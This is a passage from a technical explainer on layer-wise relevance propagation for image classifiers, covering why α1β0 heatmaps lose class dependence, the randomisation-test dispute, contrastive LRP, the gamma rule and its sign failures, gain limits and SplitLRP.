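They trace this to the matrices behind the rule. For each layer, the fractions z⁺_jk / P_k form a matrix whose column k lists how neuron k divides its relevance. Passing relevance down a layer means multiplying by that layer's matrix, so the whole backward pass multiplies the starting relevance by the product of these matrices. None of them has a negative entry.

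To see what such a product does, suppose every layer has two neurons. The first sends 70 per cent of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30 per cent to the second. The second sends 40 and 60 per cent. After one layer, an explanation of class 1 has 70 per cent of its relevance on the first neuron, and an explanation of class 2 has 40 per cent there. After two layers the figures are 61 and 52 per cent, and after five they are 57.2 and 57.0 per cent. Each layer reduces the gap to three tenths of its previous size.

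Sixt and colleagues prove a general version. If an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices approaches a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles, the product of the matrices tends to a rank-one matrix, in which every column is a multiple of a single vector. Multiplying a rank-one matrix by any starting relevance gives a multiple of that vector, so the choice of class can change the map's strength and perhaps its sign, but not its pattern. Drawing the heatmap usually removes the differences in strength too.

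The proof tracks the largest angle between any two columns of the matrix product. Each further matrix replaces the columns with non-negative mixtures of the old ones. A mixture lies between the vectors that form it, so the angle cannot grow. The proof excludes cases in which the angle might stop shrinking before it reaches zero. For example, if two non-negative columns are at right angles, the two neurons send relevance to entirely separate neurons below, so their relevance does not mix.

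Real networks meet these assumptions only in part. The theorem assumes infinitely many layers, but VGG-16 has only 16 with weights, so the theorem alone does not show how similar its maps must be. To estimate how quickly convergence happens, Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16. Non-negative matrices converged to a single direction within seven multiplications, up to the precision of the computer's arithmetic. Filling half the entries with zeros slowed convergence only a little.

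The simulation treated each convolution as if it covered a single pixel, so it measured mixing between channels but not between positions in the image. A dense layer mixes relevance across all its neurons, whereas a convolution mixes it only within a small window, so the columns for two distant neurons are orthogonal. Convergence is therefore mostly local at first. The pattern of edges within a region becomes the same for every class, while the region's brightness can still depend on the class. Sixt and colleagues add that the last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 work on a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, so a few 3 by 3 windows cover nearly all of it.

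The vector the columns converge to still depends on the image, because the fractions contain the activations. α1β0 maps can therefore follow the outlines of objects and differ sensibly from one image to the next. However, they lose the influence of the layers nearest the output, which separate one class from another.

### What the measurements show for each setting

Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network for small images, using 200 validation images. In the most direct test, they left the network unchanged and compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The methods that converge, including α1β0, scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

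They also replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two sets of random numbers and propagated each set downwards. If the product of matrices has rank one, the two results must point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity must be 1. They used five random vectors per image, which gave 1,000 such paths.

| Rule in every layer | Covered by the theorem | Outcome of the random-relevance test |
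|---|---|---|
| α1β0 | Yes | Among the fastest to converge; median similarity above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network |
| α2β1 | No | Similarity of at least 0.99 |
| α5β4 | No | Weaker convergence on VGG-16, considerable convergence on ResNet-50, noisier maps |
| LRP-0 | No | No convergence |

Surprisingly, the maps for α2β1 lose most of their dependence on the class, even though its matrices contain negative entries and the theorem therefore does not apply. Sixt and colleagues found the same in simulations that gave the negative entries a moderate weight. They offer no proof for this range, so the case against α2β1 rests on experiments with a few networks. Raising β far enough preserves the differences between classes but also brings back the noise.

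An experiment with another method, DeepLIFT, supports their diagnosis. DeepLIFT explains a prediction by comparing each activation with its value for a reference input. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each feed into the other. It converged only when Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed the fault because standard test images usually show one object, so a map that highlights the object looks right whichever class it is meant to explain. The fault may also matter less in some uses. They mention a study that used α1β0 to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features may be enough and the image contains little conflicting evidence.

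### The dispute over randomisation tests

Much of the debate about such maps has concerned a different test. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a network's trained weights by random ones, starting at the output and moving towards the input. The predictions change, so a map that explains them should change too. Sixt and colleagues ran this check on VGG-16 and found that the maps of the converging methods stayed nearly identical even after they had randomised convolutional layers. (Randomising the last layer sometimes turned an α1β0 map negative, so they also compared each map with its inverse and kept the higher similarity.)

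Binder and colleagues, who include several of LRP's original developers, replied that the randomisation test is a poor way to rank methods. They started from its disagreement with another test, in which they blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image one by one and recorded how fast the class score fell. On ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, several versions of LRP found the important regions better than the gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference input. In the randomisation test, the order was reversed.

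Noise accounts for part of the reversal. SSIM contains the covariance between two maps, which is zero for two maps of independent noise. Random speckle therefore gets almost the best possible score on the test, although it explains nothing. Gradient-based methods benefit from this because their shattered gradients make their maps noisy. A low similarity after randomisation can mean that the method depends on the weights, or only that it is noisy.

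Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should partly survive randomisation of the upper layers. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, the layers above cannot either, whether trained or random, so the patch should have no relevance before or after randomisation. They randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer and explained it with a mixture of LRP rules. The outlines of a fish and a golf ball stayed prominent, while the grass and the water stayed blank.

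Strongly active neurons have a similar effect. Suppose half the neurons in the last trained layer have activations at least ten times as large as those of the other half, and the next layer has random weights centred on zero. Binder and colleagues prove that when the stronger half pushes up a neuron in the next layer, the chance that the weaker half contributes as much to it is at most about 3 per cent. The same regions therefore tend to dominate whatever the random weights are. In networks with skip connections, part of the signal also bypasses the randomised weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution near the top of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so it was correct for the LRP map to change little.

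They conclude that one should use the test only to check whether randomisation changes a map at all, not to compare methods that pass. They accept that an explanation must depend on the network's parameters.

This reply undermines rankings based on SSIM, but it does not answer most of the objection to α1β0. Noise explains why gradient methods do well in the test, but it does not explain why α1β0 maps are almost identical. Neither the theorem nor the comparison between the correct class and a random class involves randomised weights. Strong activations and unresponsive pixels give a reason to expect the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" to be somewhat similar, but not nearly identical, since the network distinguishes the two animals and LRP-0 maps for different classes do not converge. The blurring experiment cannot settle this either, because in a photograph of one object,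 a map that is the same for every class can still mark the regions whose removal lowers the score.

Two later papers attribute the similarity to what a map represents. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that maps of this kind show the input information the network used, not how much each input mattered. On that reading, an α1β0 map could still reveal that a classifier relies on a watermark, but not which class the watermark favours. *Playing the Network Backward* compares the whole distribution of paths that relevance takes through the network, not only the pixels where the paths end. This comparison separates trained from randomised networks even where their heatmaps look alike. The backward pass therefore does depend on the upper layers, but this doesn't help a user who sees only the heatmap.

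### Subtracting another class's map

In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) found that LRP maps did not discriminate between classes and proposed contrastive LRP. The method computes one map from the score of the chosen class and a second from the scores of all the other classes. It divides each map by its own sum, subtracts the second from the first and sets negative results to zero. If the two maps share most of their pattern, the subtraction should leave what is specific to the chosen class.

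A contrastive map shows only where the evidence for this class is stronger than the evidence for the others. The two maps have equal sums after the division, so their difference sums to zero before the last step. The contrastive map therefore does not distribute the class score among the pixels, and its values have no meaning in units of the output.

Gu and colleagues report better results than with plain LRP in both visual inspection and quantitative measurements, but concede that similar classes still get similar explanations. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) gives an example of a small network where the subtraction assigns relevance to the wrong input, because the penalties from two other classes cancel the relevance of a hidden neuron that mattered.

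Sixt and colleagues object that subtracting one class's map from the other's doesn't stop the maps from converging. In the two-neuron example above, the maps for the two classes differ by only 0.24 percentage points after five layers. The contrastive map consists of this difference, and scaling it for display makes it look as strong as any other map. The difference carries information about the class, but it shrinks with every layer. Once the two maps agree to the last digit the computer stores, only rounding errors are left.

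Contrastive excitation backpropagation makes the correction at the top of the network instead. In the final dense layer, it subtracts the fractions computed from the negated weights, so inputs that count against the class start with negative relevance. The layers below continue with α1β0. Sixt and colleagues agree that this makes the maps more sensitive to the class, and that using LRP-0 in the dense layers and alpha-beta only in the convolutions does too. They warn that the maps for different classes would become alike again in a network with several more dense layers below the corrected one.

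## How does gamma favour positive contributions?

The gamma rule (LRP-γ) lies between LRP-0 and α1β0. Its formula is that of LRP-0 with enlarged positive weights:

R_j = Σ_k a_j (w_jk + γ w⁺_jk) / (Σ_i a_i (w_ik + γ w⁺_ik) + b_k + γ b⁺_k) · R_k

The sum in the denominator runs over all the neurons i that feed neuron k. The term w⁺ equals the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and b⁺ is defined the same way for the bias. A positive weight therefore becomes (1 + γ) times as large, while a negative one keeps its value. The user chooses γ, which is zero or greater. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, the documentation of a software library, shows the bias as a separate term. Samek and colleagues treat it as the weight of an extra neuron whose activation is always 1, which is equivalent.

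The same enlarged products appear in the numerator and the denominator, so a neuron's fractions, including the bias's, still add up to 1. LRP-γ therefore conserves relevance except for the share that goes to the bias.

In a ReLU network, activations are never negative, so enlarging the positive weights enlarges the positive contributions. If P is the sum of the positive contributions to neuron k and N is the magnitude of the sum of the negative ones, the denominator becomes (1 + γ)P − N, which equals z_k + γP.

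### Neurons A and B again

With γ = 0.25, neuron A's contributions of +4, +1 and −2 become +5, +1.25 and −2, which sum to 4.25. Dividing A's relevance of 3 by this sum gives about 0.71 per unit of contribution, so the inputs receive +3.53, +0.88 and −1.41. Neuron B's contributions become +5, +1.25 and −4.9, so its divisor is 1.35, compared with 0.1 under LRP-0.

| γ | Scores for neuron A | Scores for neuron B |
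|---|---|---|
| 0 (LRP-0) | +4, +1, −2 | +120, +30, −147 |
| 0.25 | +3.53, +0.88, −1.41 | +11.1, +2.8, −10.9 |
| 1 | +3, +0.75, −0.75 | +4.71, +1.18, −2.88 |
| 4 | +2.61, +0.65, −0.26 | +2.99, +0.75, −0.73 |
| ∞ (α1β0) | +2.4, +0.6, 0 | +2.4, +0.6, 0 |

Every row sums to 3 for each neuron, so as γ grows and the negative scores shrink, the positive scores must shrink by the same total amount. The rule favours positive contributions by increasing the ratio of positive to negative scores. For A, the positive scores add up to 2.5 times the size of the negative one under LRP-0, and 3.125 times at γ = 0.25. For any neuron, the rule multiplies this ratio by 1 + γ.

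B's scores are also much less sensitive to small changes than before. If its third contribution moves from −4.9 to −4.99, the first input's score rises from 11.1 to 11.9 instead of growing tenfold. An active neuron without a bias has a denominator larger than γP, which limits its scores however closely the contributions cancel. At γ = 0.25, B still has clearly larger scores than A, so the cancellation still affects the map to some extent.

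The gamma rule also treats neurons whose contributions cancel differently from neurons whose contributions are weak. Neuron C, with contributions of +0.08, +0.04 and −0.02, has the same pre-activation as B, so the epsilon rule damped both equally. With γ = 0.25 and a relevance of 3, C's inputs receive about +2.31, +1.15 and −0.46, close to their LRP-0 scores of +2.4, +1.2 and −0.6. The gamma rule changes these scores only slightly because C's positive and negative contributions hardly cancel. Multiplying all of a neuron's contributions by 10 doesn't change its LRP-γ scores, because the factor cancels between numerator and denominator. A value of γ therefore has the same meaning in every layer, unlike a fixed ε.

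### A mixture of LRP-0 and α1β0

At γ = 0 the rule is LRP-0. As γ goes to infinity, the enlarged positive contributions swamp the negative ones, and Samek and colleagues note that the rule approaches α1β0. Between these limits, the score that input j receives from neuron k is a weighted average of its scores under the two rules:

LRP-γ score = z_k / (z_k + γP) · (LRP-0 score) + γP / (z_k + γP) · (α1β0 score)

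This follows from splitting the numerator z_jk + γ z⁺_jk into its two terms. At γ = 0.25, neuron A's scores are a weighted average of its LRP-0 scores (71 per cent) and its α1β0 scores (29 per cent). For neuron B, the weights are 7 per cent and 93 per cent. The more closely a neuron's contributions cancel, the more weight α1β0 gets, even though γ is the same for every neuron. B's scores remain high because the LRP-0 part, 7 per cent of 120, is larger than the α1β0 part, 93 per cent of 2.4.

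A continuous setting is useful because neither limit suits a deep image classifier well. LRP-0 heatmaps are noisy, and α1β0 heatmaps look nearly the same for every class. Samek and colleagues argue for some preference for positive contributions in convolutional layers. They say that when many such layers are stacked, it is hard to determine whether each pixel raised or lowered the score, and more practical to assign relevance to a group of pixels. Favouring positive contributions has this effect, and a moderate γ achieves it without discarding the negative evidence. The user can also choose a different γ for each layer.

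### What a larger γ costs

Raising γ first weakens negative evidence. At γ = 4, the input that lowered neuron A's activation has a relevance score of −0.26, compared with −2 under LRP-0. If many neurons behaved like A, the traffic sign that lowered the "castle" score would lose most of its blue in the heatmap.

A large γ may also make the map less sensitive to the class. Sixt and colleagues' theorem for α1β0 does not cover a finite γ, because the matrices that pass relevance down still have negative entries. As γ grows, though, those entries shrink towards zero and the matrices approach the ones that the theorem covers. Their experiments with α2β1 also showed that maps can lose most of their dependence on the class while negative entries remain. A very large γ would probably have the same effect, but the theorem does not give a value at which it begins.

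The user also has to choose γ. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, Samek and colleagues suggest trying α1β0 in every hidden layer as a default, partly because it leaves nothing to tune, though they say it tends to be somewhat too unselective on typical image classifiers. If explanation quality can be measured objectively, they recommend searching over rules and their settings. Many users instead keep their library's default γ, which is 0.25 in both Julia-XAI and Zennit, a Python library for LRP. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) uses LRP with γ = 0.25 as a baseline.

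### Negative inputs

LRP-γ enlarges contributions based on the sign of the weight, not the sign of the contribution. The two signs match only if the activation is positive. If the activation is negative, a positive weight makes a negative contribution, and the rule enlarges it.

Suppose neuron B gets its third contribution, −4.9, from an activation of −1 and a weight of +4.9. All three weights are now positive, so γ = 0.25 multiplies every contribution by 1.25, and the factor cancels out of the fraction. The scores are +120, +30 and −147, the same as under LRP-0, so the rule has not reduced the cancellation it was meant to fix.

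(If activations and weights are both non-negative, γ also has no effect, but then there is no cancellation to fix. Zimmermann and Loho split a trained ReLU network into two streams with only non-negative weights and set γ to zero for this reason.)

The result is worse if all three activations are −1. To produce the same contributions, the weights must be −4, −1 and +4.9. The rule then enlarges only the negative contribution, from −4.9 to about −6.1, and the denominator becomes −1.125. The scores are −10.7, −2.7 and +16.3. Every score has the wrong sign, but they still sum to 3, so a check of conservation would not reveal the error.

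The problem does not arise in hidden layers that receive their inputs from ReLU neurons. It often does in the first layer, because programs usually shift pixel values to average near zero, which makes many of them negative. Samek and colleagues recommend rules designed for that layer instead.

### Negative pre-activations

The rule can also fail when all the inputs are positive but the neuron's pre-activation is negative. Neuron E has contributions of +4 and −5, so P = 4, N = 5 and the pre-activation is −1. With γ = 0.25, the positive contribution grows to +5 and the denominator is zero.

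Suppose E is an output neuron and the relevance to share is its own score, −1. LRP-0 returns +4 and −5, which is a sensible account of that score. At γ = 0.2, the denominator is −0.2 and the scores are +24 and −25. At γ = 0.3, the denominator is +0.2 and the scores are −26 and +25, so a small change in γ has reversed both signs. Increasing γ moves the denominator away from zero when the pre-activation is positive, but towards zero and then past it when the pre-activation is negative.

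A small ε in the denominator prevents the program from dividing by zero but does not make the scores meaningful. By default, Zennit adds one millionth with the same sign as the denominator. At γ = 0.25, E's inputs would then receive scores of about −5 million and +5 million, which sum to zero instead of −1.

As with an ε added without its sign, the failure is mostly harmless if a ReLU directly follows the neuron, because E would then have no relevance to pass down. The failure matters for negative class scores, for networks that predict quantities and for activation functions that can output negative values.

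Some networks built from ReLUs are affected too. In the GitHub discussion *Numerical instability in ResNet50 heatmaps*, a Zennit user who used γ = 0.25 in the lower layers reported that nearly all the visible relevance for a photograph of a castle was concentrated in a few spots. One participant suggested that the gamma rule did not suit the network's skip connections. In a ResNet, the last convolution of each block has no ReLU of its own. The network adds the convolution's output to the signal from the skip connection, then applies a ReLU to the sum. A neuron in that convolution can therefore have a negative output and still carry relevance, as E does.

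Another test in the discussion, on the smaller ResNet18 with the biases left out of the calculation, gave better results with γ = 4 than with the default. This fits the explanation, since at γ = 4 the denominator is zero only if N is five times P, which should be rarer than N being 1.25 times P, the condition at the default. A larger γ makes a zero denominator less likely but still possible, and it has the drawbacks described above.

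### The generalised gamma rule

The participant proposed that the rule favour positive contributions when the neuron's output is positive and negative contributions when it is negative. This always moves the denominator away from zero. In a small, informal experiment with this version, the total relevance at the input stayed bounded and the heatmaps looked sensible. Another participant pointed out that the downsampling shortcuts in ResNet50 cause a separate artefact, which changing the gamma rule would not remove.

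Andéol, Kawakami and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization*, define such a rule for networks with leaky ReLUs. A leaky ReLU multiplies a negative pre-activation by a factor between 0 and 1 instead of replacing it with zero, so both the inputs and the outputs of a layer can be negative. Their formula treats each combination of signs separately:

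| Activation | Weight | Contribution | Enlarged if z_k is positive | Enlarged if z_k is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive | Yes | No |
| Positive | Negative | Negative | No | Yes |
| Negative | Positive | Negative | No | Yes |
| Negative | Negative | Positive | Yes | No |

The rule thus enlarges whichever contributions have the same sign as the pre-activation. In terms of contributions, the fraction of R_k that goes to input j is

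(z_jk + γ z⁺_jk) / ((1 + γ)P − N) if z_k is positive

(z_jk − γ z⁻_jk) / (P − (1 + γ)N) if z_k is negative

Here z⁺_jk and z⁻_jk mean the same as in the alpha-beta rule. As with the contributions, a positive bias counts towards P and a negative one towards N, so the rule enlarges the bias only if it has the same sign as the pre-activation.

For neuron E with γ = 0.25, the contributions become +4 and −6.25, and the denominator is −2.25. The inputs receive about +1.78 and −2.78, which sum to −1 and have the correct signs. The version of neuron B with three activations of −1 again receives the ordinary scores of +11.1, +2.8 and −10.9, because the rule now depends only on the contributions and not on how activations and weights produced them.

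As γ goes to infinity, E's scores approach 0 and −1. These are the scores from α1β0 with the roles of the two signs exchanged, the same correction that the alpha-beta rule needs for negative pre-activations. Andéol and colleagues note that at γ = 0 the procedure is equivalent to gradient × input, as it is in ordinary ReLU networks.

They used the rule to examine a network they had trained to represent black-and-white handwritten digits and coloured digits from photographs in a similar way. They set γ to 0.25 in the first 17 layers, where they say robustness is needed most, and to 0 in layers 18 to 35. When they changed the colours of synthetic digits, the heatmap colours changed to match, and they concluded that the network still used colour. Part of this match may come from the rule itself, which multiplies by the input value and so gives no relevance to a colour channel whose value is zero.

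The generalised rule takes more computation than the original, which applies the four steps of LRP-0 to one copy of the layer with enlarged positive weights. The generalised rule processes positive and negative activations separately, with different weights for each, and does this once for positive and once for negative pre-activations. It therefore needs four modified products, plus the ordinary product that determines the sign of z_k.

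Zennit's documentation describes the two versions as equivalent when all inputs are positive. This holds in the hidden layers of a plain ReLU network, but it fails for a negative output score even with positive inputs, as in neuron E. The documentation for version 0.4.7 still listed the original rule, and by version 0.5.0 Zennit had adopted the generalised one under the same name. Two ResNet heatmaps made with "LRP-γ" at γ = 0.25 can therefore differ because of the library version alone.

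## How much evidence of each sign does each rule pass on?

LRP-0 and the epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules all divide relevance among contributions of the same sign in proportion to their size. For example, neuron A's first input contributes four times as much as its second, so it gets four times as much relevance under every rule. The rules differ only in how much relevance they give to the positive contributions as a group and to the negative contributions as a group, so these two totals for each neuron are enough to compare them.

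### Two shares per neuron

Take an active ReLU neuron k with no bias and no negative inputs, so that P is greater than N. Its positive contributions receive A_k times its relevance in total, and its negative ones −B_k times. (The subscripts distinguish these shares from neurons A and B.)

We get both shares by adding up the scores of each sign in the published formulas. Under LRP-0, every score is z_jk R_k / (P − N). The positive contributions sum to P and the negative ones to −N, so A_k = P / (P − N) and B_k = N / (P − N). The epsilon rule adds ε to both denominators. The gamma rule replaces P with (1 + γ)P throughout. Under the alpha-beta rule, the shares are the constants α and β.

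The sum A_k + B_k is the neuron's gain, the total absolute relevance it sends down divided by the absolute relevance it received. A neuron with a high gain turns a little relevance into large positive and negative scores.

| Rule | A_k | B_k | Limit on the gain | Gain of neurons A and B | Ratio of negative to positive relevance | Conserves relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | P / (P − N) | N / (P − N) | None | 2.3 and 99 | N / P, the true ratio | Yes |
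| LRP-ε | P / (P − N + ε) | N / (P − N + ε) | (P + N) / ε | 1.75 and 9 at ε = 1 | N / P, the true ratio | No, ε absorbs part |
| LRP-γ | (1 + γ)P / ((1 + γ)P − N) | N / ((1 + γ)P − N) | (2 + γ) / γ | 1.9 and 8.3 at γ = 0.25 | The true ratio divided by 1 + γ | Yes |
| α1β0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | Always 0 | Yes |
| α2β1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 and 3 | Always 1/2 | Yes, if N is not zero |

The gain for LRP-γ is ((1 + γ)P + N) / ((1 + γ)P − N). It has a limit because N is smaller than P, which makes the numerator less than (2 + γ)P and the denominator more than γP. In every active neuron, the gain therefore stays below 9 at γ = 0.25 and below 3 at γ = 1, so α2β1 always has a higher gain than LRP-γ with γ = 1.

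The epsilon limit is weaker because it grows with the scale of the contributions, whereas the gamma limit depends only on γ.

### Why the rules have to give something up

If a rule conserves relevance, then A_k − B_k = 1 and the gain is 1 + 2B_k. Such a rule can lower the gain only by passing on less negative relevance.

If the rule must also keep the true ratio between the signs, so that B_k / A_k = N / P, the only solution is LRP-0, whose gain has no limit. No rule of this form can therefore conserve relevance, keep the true ratio and limit the gain all at once in every neuron. The epsilon rule does not conserve relevance, while the gamma and alpha-beta rules do not keep the true ratio.

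The version of alpha-beta that chooses β for each neuron, up to a cap of 3, conserves relevance. It too loses the true balance, but only when the gain exceeds 7. It then shows less negative evidence than the balance requires.

Pixel scores can be read as parts of the class score only if the rule conserves relevance, while judging whether a region contained mostly supporting or mostly conflicting evidence requires a rule that preserves the balance between the two.

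### Gains over many layers

The total absolute relevance in a layer is at most the total in the layer above times the largest gain of any neuron in that higher layer. These factors multiply across layers. The total cannot grow under α1β0, but ten layers of α2β1 can multiply it by up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and ten layers of LRP-γ at γ = 0.25 by up to about 3.5 billion.

Max-pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small group of neurons. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) describes the usual treatment, which gives all the relevance to the neuron that had the largest value. This step has a gain of 1 and leaves the sign unchanged, so it does not change the product.

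These products are upper limits because relevance of opposite signs cancels when it arrives at the same neuron. Under α2β1, an input that excites one neuron and inhibits another might receive +6 from the first and −3 from the second. Its relevance is then +3, so the total absolute relevance falls from 9 to 3. The total reaches the product only if all the relevance arriving at each neuron has the same sign and every neuron has the largest gain, which is very unlikely in a deep network.

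Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, derive limits of this kind to study how quickly an average of many LRP maps converges. For the alpha-beta rule with a starting relevance of 1, they prove that after t layers the positive scores sum to at most

2^(t−1) · (1 + β)^t

and the negative ones to at most 2^(t−1) · β · (1 + β)^(t−1) in absolute value. For ten layers of α2β1, that allows 524,288 units of positive and 262,144 of negative relevance. The product of the gains is a tighter limit, since it allows 59,049 units for both signs together. The proof loses precision when it rounds the smaller of two terms up to the larger, which contributes a factor of 2 at almost every layer. For α1β0 the formula allows a total of 512 after ten layers, although the rule can never pass on more than the original 1.

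Neither limit for alpha-beta depends on the network's weights. The corresponding limit for a gradient is a product of the sizes of all the weight matrices, so it grows with the weights. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan compare the alpha-beta rule to gradient clipping, which caps the size of gradients.

Their limit for the gamma rule holds when γ is greater than 1 and N is less than √γ times P, so it also covers some neurons with negative pre-activations, which the limit of (2 + γ) / γ does not. At γ = 100, for example, N can be almost ten times P, and a neuron still passes on at most 1.11 times its relevance to the positive contributions and 0.11 times to the negative ones.

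They also removed the highest-scoring parts of 1,000 ImageNet test images to test how well different settings identified what the network used. Performance worsened when β was too high or γ too low, which are the settings with the highest gains. But gain in active neurons cannot be the whole explanation. On SwinV2-T, a transformer for images, they show γ = 10 as an example of too low a value and γ = 1,000 as an appropriate one, yet an active neuron's gain is already below 1.2 at γ = 10. A likelier cause is that the gamma rule can fail for neurons with negative pre-activations, which SwinV2-T has no ReLUs to switch off. At γ = 10, the rule's denominator is zero when N is 11 times P.

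### How signs combine across layers

The shares A_k and B_k apply to relevance of either sign. If a neuron's relevance is negative, the positive contributions to it receive negative relevance, because they excited a neuron that counted against the class.

Suppose the upper layers use LRP-ε and give neuron A a relevance of +3 and another neuron, F, a relevance of −2. If the explained class is "Bernese mountain dog", F might respond to a cat's fur. The same three inputs feed both neurons, contributing +4, +1 and −2 to A and −1, +1 and +3 to F.

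If the layer containing A and F uses α1β0, A sends the three inputs +2.4, +0.6 and 0, and F sends them 0, −0.5 and −1.5. The totals are +2.4, +0.1 and −1.5. The third input appears in blue on the heatmap, even though α1β0 gives no relevance to negative contributions, because F received negative relevance from the upper layers.

LRP-0 in the same layer would give totals of about +4.7, +0.3 and −4. It counts the third input twice as evidence against the class, once for inhibiting A and once for exciting F. It also gives the first input an extra +0.7 for inhibiting F, since this reduces the evidence against the class. α1β0 ignores both inhibitory effects and passes relevance only through the connections that excited A or F.

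Layers that use α1β0 cannot increase the total negative relevance, whatever rule the layers above them use. The difference between the positive and negative totals stays the same because the rule conserves relevance, and their sum cannot grow because the gain is 1. Both totals therefore either stay the same or shrink by equal amounts. In the example, they fall from 3 and 2 to 2.5 and 1.5 because the second input receives relevance of both signs.

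Kohlbrenner and colleagues show the effect on VGG-16 with a picture of a dog and a cat. They use the epsilon rule in the dense layers and α1β0 in the convolutional layers, and the maps contain blue regions, which mark evidence against the chosen class. They add that the network has learned to tell the two animals apart in one picture, although each training image had only one label. If every layer used α1β0 and the output were positive, the maps could not contain blue regions.

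### Keeping the two signs in separate streams

All the rules so far work on a network that has already subtracted N from P. Zimmermann and Loho avoid the subtraction by splitting a trained ReLU network f into two networks, g and h, with f = g − h. Both are monotone, so raising an input never lowers their output. Zimmermann and Loho consider monotone networks easier to interpret because evidence can only accumulate.

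The split depends on the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

In the first layer, with non-negative inputs, a equals P and b equals N, so the g stream carries the larger of P and N, and the h stream carries N. Neuron A becomes 5 and 2, and neuron B becomes 5 and 4.9. Their differences are the original activations, 3 and 0.1, but neither stream carries a remainder as small as 0.1. In later layers, positive weights connect each stream to itself, and negative weights connect it to the other stream with their signs removed, so every weight in the split network is non-negative.

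Without subtraction, the activations grow quickly. When Zimmermann and Loho left the activations unscaled, the values reached about 10¹⁸ in the late layers of VGG-16, with numerical errors of about 10⁹. LRP then produced almost blank maps with a few meaningless specks. Zimmermann and Loho therefore multiply a layer's activations by 0.1 whenever one of them exceeds 10, then shift the two streams so that their difference again matches the original network.

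Their version of LRP, SplitLRP, starts from the output of g and applies LRP-0 with a tiny ε. It gives each neuron one relevance score in each stream. They interpret the first score as evidence for the prediction and the second as evidence against it, and subtract the second from the first to get a combined map. The two sets of scores add up to the output of g, not to the class score.

SplitLRP can also send relevance through neurons that were inactive in the original network. If P = 2 and N = 5, both streams carry 5. These values cancel in f but not in g, and SplitLRP starts only from g.

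Zimmermann and Loho tested the method on 566 ImageNet images with outlines of the objects. The table gives the share of images whose highest-scoring pixel lay on the object, a measure of how much relevance fell on the object, and a measure of how far the class score dropped as they removed the highest-scoring 20 per cent of pixels. Higher is better for all three. The layer listed is where they read off the map.

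| Network | Method and layer | Highest pixel on object | Relevance on object | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | SplitLRP, layer 7 | 0.857 | 0.092 | 2.290 |
| VGG-16 | SplitLRP, layer 26 | 0.871 | 0.588 | 1.473 |
| VGG-16 | LRP-γ, layer 0 | 0.680 | 0.615 | 1.918 |
| VGG-16 | LRP-γ, layer 14 | 0.611 | 0.577 | 2.255 |
| VGG-16 | Random map | 0.458 | 0.425 | 1.585 |
| ResNet18 | SplitLRP, first convolution | 0.587 | 0.506 | 0.697 |
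| ResNet18 | LRP-γ, first convolution | 0.852 | 0.656 | 1.737 |
| ResNet18 | Random map | 0.440 | 0.425 | 1.067 |

On VGG-16, SplitLRP finds a pixel on the object more often than LRP-γ at γ = 0.25, but no single layer does well on all three measures. On ResNet18, SplitLRP is worse than LRP-γ throughout, and removing its highest-scoring pixels lowers the class score less than removing random ones. These comparisons use only SplitLRP's positive stream, so they do not show whether the second stream adds useful information about negative evidence.

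SplitLRP's maps also barely depend on the upper layers. When Zimmermann and Loho replaced the weights of VGG-16's last three layers with random ones, the new pixel ranking had a correlation of at least 0.999 with the original. They attribute this to the very large gradients that non-negative weights produce. The theorem of Sixt and colleagues suggests a related explanation. In a network without negative contributions, LRP-0 and α1β0 are the same rule, so SplitLRP shares α1β0's tendency to produce similar maps for different classes.

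A method that allows some cancellation did better. SplitGrad subtracts an adjustable amount from the gradients of the split network, then averages them over the channels of a layer. At one end of the range, the result is the original network's gradient up to a constant factor, and the pixel with the highest value lay on the object in 90 per cent of the VGG-16 images. With no subtraction, the two signs never cancelled and the figure was 40 per cent, below that of a random map. An intermediate setting reached 96 per cent. SplitCAM, which also multiplies by the activations, reached 94 per cent at its best setting in the main comparison, against 89 per cent for the best existing method.

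Zimmermann and Loho also trained pairs of networks from scratch on handwritten digits, giving g the image and h the same image with black and white swapped. The gradient of g then highlighted strokes that were present, and the gradient of h highlighted places where a stroke was missing. The fully connected pair had a median accuracy of 98.6 per cent, against 98.4 per cent for an ordinary fully connected network. The convolutional pair had 98.2 per cent, against 99.2 per cent for an ordinary convolutional network.

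## Do the rules follow from a theory?

Bach and colleagues proposed the epsilon and alpha-beta rules as practical fixes. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), Montavon, Bach and colleagues introduced deep Taylor decomposition, an attempt to derive such rules from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point. Several LRP rules follow from deep Taylor decomposition for a single neuron, but researchers disagree about whether the derivation holds in a deep network.

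### From one expansion to many

A first-order Taylor expansion of a score f around a reference input x̃ is

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ_i (x_i − x̃_i) · ∂f/∂x_i, with the derivatives taken at x̃

If the score at x̃ is zero, x̃ is a root point and the terms of the sum divide the whole score among the inputs. For the castle photograph, x̃ would be an altered picture with a "castle" score of zero.

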